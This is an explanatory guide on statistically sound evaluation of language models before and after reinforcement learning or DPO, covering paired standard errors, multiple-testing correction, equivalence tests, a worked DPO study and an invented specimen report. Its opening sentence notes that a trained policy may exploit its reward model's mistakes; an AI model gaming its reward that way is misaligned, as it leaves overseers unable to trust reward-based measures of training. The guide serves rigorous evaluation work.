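The reward model used in training can't be used to judge whether the training worked, because the policy may have learned to exploit its mistakes. People should compare answers to held-out prompts by the models from before and after training, without knowing which model wrote which. If that costs too much, a separate reward model can score the answers instead, preferably one trained on different people's judgements so that it doesn't share the first one's errors.

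A gain on held-out questions is still in-distribution if the questions come from the same source as the training data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used verifiable rewards to train one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions. On the MATH benchmark, both copies scored 74.0% on the test questions, up from 68.8% before training. On HeadQA, a set of healthcare questions, they scored 75.2% and 75.6%, up from 52.2%. Training on the test questions gave almost no advantage, so doing well on unseen questions of the same kind is weak evidence of wider ability.

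The report should also give the KL divergence from the starting model, which helps show whether a method preserved more ability only because it changed the model less. The number means little without the direction of the divergence, the prompts used, and whether it is per token or per response. A divergence of 0.05 per token adds up to 10 over a 200-token response. Measuring it on general prompts as well as training prompts is useful because the two values can differ.

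### The tests and how to run them

Developers should choose the benchmarks before training and report all of them. Even if a model hasn't changed, each test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a significant change. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A developer who picks benchmarks after training can report a gain that arose by chance, or leave out a loss.

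Holm's correction limits the false alarms. It ranks the p-values (each the chance of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed) from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The software library described in *evalci* (2026) applies such corrections to every comparison it runs, including those a user might prefer to omit. The correction also makes real losses harder to detect, so the report should show the uncorrected intervals beside the corrected results.

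An average can hide large changes that cancel out, as the average of GPT-4's exam results did. This can also happen within a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH. The models' average scores over all five levels were nearly identical, but the models trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones. Reporting scores for each difficulty level would show this difference.

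The model should get the same prompts, number of attempts and token limit before and after training. Giving only the trained model extra attempts can raise its score even if training didn't improve it. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that several widely cited gains shrank or disappeared when they matched attempts, prompts and dataset versions.

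Small technical choices in evaluation can affect a model's score more than the training does. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computing cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), Singh changed only the filter that extracts final answers from a model's text, and accuracy on school mathematics rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

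Reports should also include the number of unanswered questions. Tu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a version trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning. The number of factual questions without a usable answer fell from 1,136 to 103, but accuracy on the questions that both models attempted also fell, from 12.5% to 10.0%. A model trained only to imitate reasoning examples left 102 unanswered, so the change isn't specific to reinforcement learning. The count includes every response from which the grader couldn't extract an answer, so some of these responses may reflect formatting rather than caution.

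### Repeated runs and the choice of checkpoint

Researchers need to repeat both the evaluation and the training. Repeating the evaluation shows how much a finished model's score varies between sets of sampled answers, and training again with different random seeds shows whether the method has the same effect each time.

Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models 20 times each and recommend at least ten runs on small tests such as AIME. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs. With 30 independent questions, it can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure probably describes the gap between the best and worst runs. Either way, a single run is unreliable. Several published gains for 1.5-billion-parameter models, all trained with verifiable rewards, were within the starting model's variation between runs.

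Repeated runs on the same questions don't show how much the result depends on which questions were chosen. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this source of error data noise. Suppose each of two models always gives the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would never change the scores, but a different set of 100 questions easily could.

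Developers also have to set the rule for choosing a checkpoint before they see the results. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Developers can avoid this bias by setting the final training step in advance and reporting that checkpoint, or by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting scores on another.

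### How precise is a difference?

Two models that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones hard. A paired comparison uses this by looking at each question's change. A question counts as −1 if the model used to get it right and now gets it wrong, +1 for the reverse, and 0 if nothing changed. If F is the share lost and G the share gained, the average of these values is G − F and the average of their squares is F + G. The variance is the second minus the square of the first, which is the formula that Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive for compressed models. Over n questions, the standard error of the change is

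$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{F + G - (G - F)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose reinforcement learning loses 6% of the answers and gains 5%, a net change of −1 point. MMLU has 14,042 questions and GPQA Diamond has 198:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06+0.05-0.01^2}{14{,}042}} \approx 0.0028, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.06+0.05-0.01^2}{198}} \approx 0.0236$$

The standard errors are therefore 0.28 points on MMLU and 2.4 on GPQA Diamond. The 95% intervals (1.96 standard errors each way) run from about −1.5 to −0.5 on MMLU and from −5.6 to +3.6 on GPQA Diamond. Only the MMLU interval excludes zero, so only MMLU would show the loss. GPQA Diamond would show a statistically significant loss in only about 6% of such experiments. Detecting a one-point loss 80% of the time would take about 8,600 questions.

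Pairing matters even on MMLU. If accuracy falls from 70% to 69% and the analyst treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error nearly doubles to 0.55 points. The interval for the change then runs from −2.1 to +0.1 points, so the loss seems to be within the noise.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but reading tests ask many questions about each passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for DROP, SQuAD and QuAC. If dᵢ is the change on question i and d̄ is the average change, then

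$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^{2}}$$

where c runs over the passages. When all the questions about a passage move together, their deviations add up before squaring and the error grows. For a single model's DROP score, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34, compared with 0.44 when he ignored the passages. A drop of two points on DROP could therefore look decisive and mean little.

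Sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores reduces the noise from the model's own randomness. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, which has 164 questions, two models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference. With pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points can be enough. Lowering the temperature also makes answers more consistent, but Miller advises against doing it for that reason because it changes the behaviour under test.

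Testing the pre-RL checkpoint twice is a simple check on the whole procedure. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,282 questions, 1.3% of its results flipped between right and wrong, though its accuracy changed by only 0.02 points. If a rerun produces a statistically significant change, something is wrong with the error estimate. Faulty estimates may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small. If the standard error in the MMLU example were too small by that much, the true value would be between 0.47 and 0.70, and at the upper end the one-point loss would no longer be clear.

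### Showing that little was lost

"No significant change" means that the test didn't detect a change. On GPQA Diamond, the interval from −5.6 to +3.6 includes both zero and a loss of five points. A smaller benchmark is more likely to miss a real loss, so treating "no significant change" as reassurance gives developers an incentive to test less.

An equivalence test requires the developer to show that any change is too small to matter. The developer first declares a margin, m, the largest change that would be unimportant. The test then assumes a true change of at least m in either direction, rather than no change, and checks whether the data rule this out. The usual version, called TOST (two one-sided tests), tests separately whether the change is above −m and whether it is below +m, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m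 and +m.

In the MMLU example, the 90% interval runs from −1.5 to −0.5 points. The loss is statistically significant, but the result still passes an equivalence test with a two-point margin because the model got worse by less than two points. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on Korean and English puzzles, contains real cases like this. Four models had detectable differences of up to 4.8 points between the languages, but all four passed an equivalence test with a ten-point margin. Whether a 4.8-point difference matters depends on the use, and a ten-point margin would be far too generous for most claims that training preserved an ability.

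On GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval runs from −4.9 to +2.9. The result fails the test with a margin of two or three points and just passes with a margin of five. A developer who chose the margin after seeing the interval could always pick one that the result would pass. A reviewer suggested a margin of seven points after the main results were known, so *PRISM* (2026) labels the resulting test exploratory.

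The number of questions needed depends on the margin and on how many answers change. Singh gives this formula for an 80% chance of passing when the true change is zero:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^{2}(F + G)$$

If 11% of answers change, a two-point margin requires about 1,700 questions and a one-point margin about 6,800. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, enough for a margin of only about six points. Singh calculates that MMLU requires 2,164 questions for a two-point margin, but that figure comes from compressed models, and reinforcement learning may change more answers than compression does. The required number of questions rises if the true change isn't zero.

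Few developers declare a numerical margin for equivalence in advance or release their model's answers to individual test questions. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, taken from papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, and found neither for any of them. Releasing the answers lets readers calculate the paired errors themselves.

Variation between training runs can also make a comparison fail the test. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning over eight seeds. On one task, the average difference was only 0.30 points, but the comparison failed because the interval, from −2.04 to +2.64, extended beyond the two-point margin.

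When checking for side effects, developers may need only the lower half of the test. A gain does not contradict the claim that an ability survived, so only the lower end of the interval has to be above −m.

### A DPO study that used these tests

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) shows what these precautions add. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with a form of DPO that also trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, so the reward was implicit in the policy. About two-thirds of the training pairs favoured long analytical answers over shorter ones with the numbers and dates removed. The rest favoured the correct software tool over a wrong one.

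Yuan compared the exact SFT checkpoint with the model after a fixed 180 steps, using eight training seeds and three tests of 160 questions about company filings. In the extraction test, the model had to return a company's stock symbol, a section and a date. In the tool test, it had to write a structured request to a piece of software. In the routing test, it had to reply with one of five category labels and nothing else.

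The margin was five points, or eight questions. An ability passed only if its 90% intervals across seeds and across questions both fell within the margin, and its score changed by no more than five points in at least seven of the eight seeds.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Change | 90% interval, seeds | 90% interval, questions | Result at ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Equivalent |
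| Tool request | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Not equivalent |

The tool test would have passed if Yuan had looked only at variation between seeds. But the 45 correct answers the model lost across the eight runs came from just 17 questions, so a different set of questions might have produced a larger loss. The interval across questions accounts for this.

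One training run isn't enough to estimate the loss reliably. In the routing results, the loss ranged from 17 to 45 points across eight runs. Any one of these runs would have revealed serious damage, but could have given a misleading idea of its size.

Careful scoring prevented a false report of collapse on the extraction test. Partway through training, the model had started to write "1" where the reference had "Item 1". Average accuracy was 61.6% under exact matching, but 98.8% when the scorer accepted both forms. At the end of training, the difference still affected 9% of answers, which would probably have been enough to fail the equivalence test under exact matching.

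A more lenient scorer can also hide damage, so it was important that Yuan set the rule before the main experiment, after finding the problem in pilot runs. Even under this rule, the model did poorly on the routing test because it invented category labels that no program could use. If the software that reads the extraction results accepts only "Item 1", then "1" is a real failure too. It is safest to report both the strict and the lenient scores.

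Two of the eight seeds repeated the pilot runs, but the three results were the same without them. The plan is dated June 2026, but Yuan didn't make the repository public until October, so nobody else can confirm when he settled the plan. The study's in-distribution evidence is also weak, because it reports how strongly the model separated preferred from rejected responses but not whether people or a separate judge liked its answers better. The measured separation also depended on numerical precision. The same trained weights gave a separation of about 7 on a 4-bit version of the model and about 3 on the 16-bit version.

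### A curve instead of a ratio

Dividing the general loss by the in-distribution gain and reporting only the ratio would hide information, as the invented run below shows. In this run, people compare each checkpoint's answers with the starting model's, so a 50% win rate would mean no gain.

| Step | People prefer the trained model (%) | Gain over 50% | Change on IFEval | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
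| 200 | 56 | 6 | −1.3 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 60 | 10 | −3.0 | 0.30 |
| 600 | 61 | 11 | −7.0 | 0.64 |

Between steps 400 and 600, the model gained one point of preference and lost four on IFEval. The final ratio of 0.64 doesn't show this late drop because it averages over the whole run, in which the model lost about two-thirds of a point on IFEval for each point of preference it gained. A developer who saw all three checkpoints would probably stop at step 400.

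The ratio of benchmark loss to preference gain is also unreliable when the gain is small. If the gain is one point with an interval from −2 to +4, the ratio could have almost any value. When the benchmark improves, the ratio can rank the worse run first. A run with a preference gain of 2 and a benchmark gain of 1 has a ratio of −0.5, while a run with gains of 20 and 1 has a ratio of −0.05. If lower is better, the first run ranks higher, although the second is clearly better. The two quantities also have different units, so a ratio of 1 doesn't mean that the benefit and the harm are equal.

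A trade-off curve shows the gain from training and the effect on a general ability separately, so readers can compare two methods at any gain that both reached. Each important ability needs its own curve.

A training curve can be smooth and still unreliable. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so the curve doesn't show data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Wang gives an example from software engineering in which one training method scored above another at every step. On a single pair of checkpoints, even a paired analysis found the difference only marginally significant, at 1.7 standard errors. Averaging five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

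### A specimen report

Everything in the two tables below is invented except the sizes of the named benchmarks. The results come from the last checkpoint of the run above.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting model | SFT checkpoint, released with the report |
| Training | PPO for 600 steps on preference prompts, scored by a reward model, and mathematics problems with checked answers |
| Control | Same checkpoint, prompts and steps, with a constant score in place of the reward model's |
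| KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over the trained model's responses | 12 per response on held-out preference prompts, 4 on benchmark prompts |
| Benchmarks and margin | Chosen before training; ±2 points |
| Test conditions | Same prompts, temperature, answer filter and 8,000-token limit for all models |
| Training seeds | Three; seed 1 named in advance as the main run |
| Checkpoint | Step 600, fixed in advance |

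In the results, "lost" is the percentage of questions that went from right to wrong, and "gained" is the percentage that went from wrong to right. The last column uses 90% intervals.

| Measure (number of items) | Before → after | Lost / gained | Change (95% interval) | Seeds 2 and 3 | Control | Against ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In-distribution gain** | | | | | | |
| Preferred by people (1,000) | 50 → 61 | – | +11.0 (+8.0 to +14.0) | +9.5, +12.1 | +2.0 | – |
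| Preferred by a separate reward model (1,000) | 50 → 66 | – | +16.0 (+13.1 to +18.9) | +14.2, +17.0 | +1.1 | – |
| **General benchmarks** | | | | | | |
| MMLU (14,042) | 70.0 → 69.0 | 6.0 / 5.0 | −1.0 (−1.5 to −0.5) | −0.7, −1.1 | −0.8 | Loss, but under 2 |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | 51.0 → 50.0 | 6.1 / 5.1 | −1.0 (−5.7 to +3.6) | +2.0, −3.0 | +0.5 | Not settled |
| IFEval (541) | 80.0 → 73.0 | 11.1 / 4.1 | −7.0 (−10.3 to −3.8) | −5.2, −9.1 | −0.4 | Loss of more than 2 |
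| DROP, F1, clustered by passage (9,622) | 71.0 → 70.6 | – | −0.4 (−1.4 to +0.6) | −0.6, +0.1 | −0.3 | Change under 2 |
| Coding (1,000) | 40.0 → 44.0 | 5.0 / 9.0 | +4.0 (+1.7 to +6.3) | +3.1, +4.6 | +3.6 | Gain of more than 2 |

People prefer the trained model's answers, and its clearest loss is in following precise instructions. The control's IFEval score barely changed, which suggests that the reward model caused that loss. The control lost almost as much as the trained model on MMLU and gained almost as much in coding, so the reward model probably had little to do with either change.
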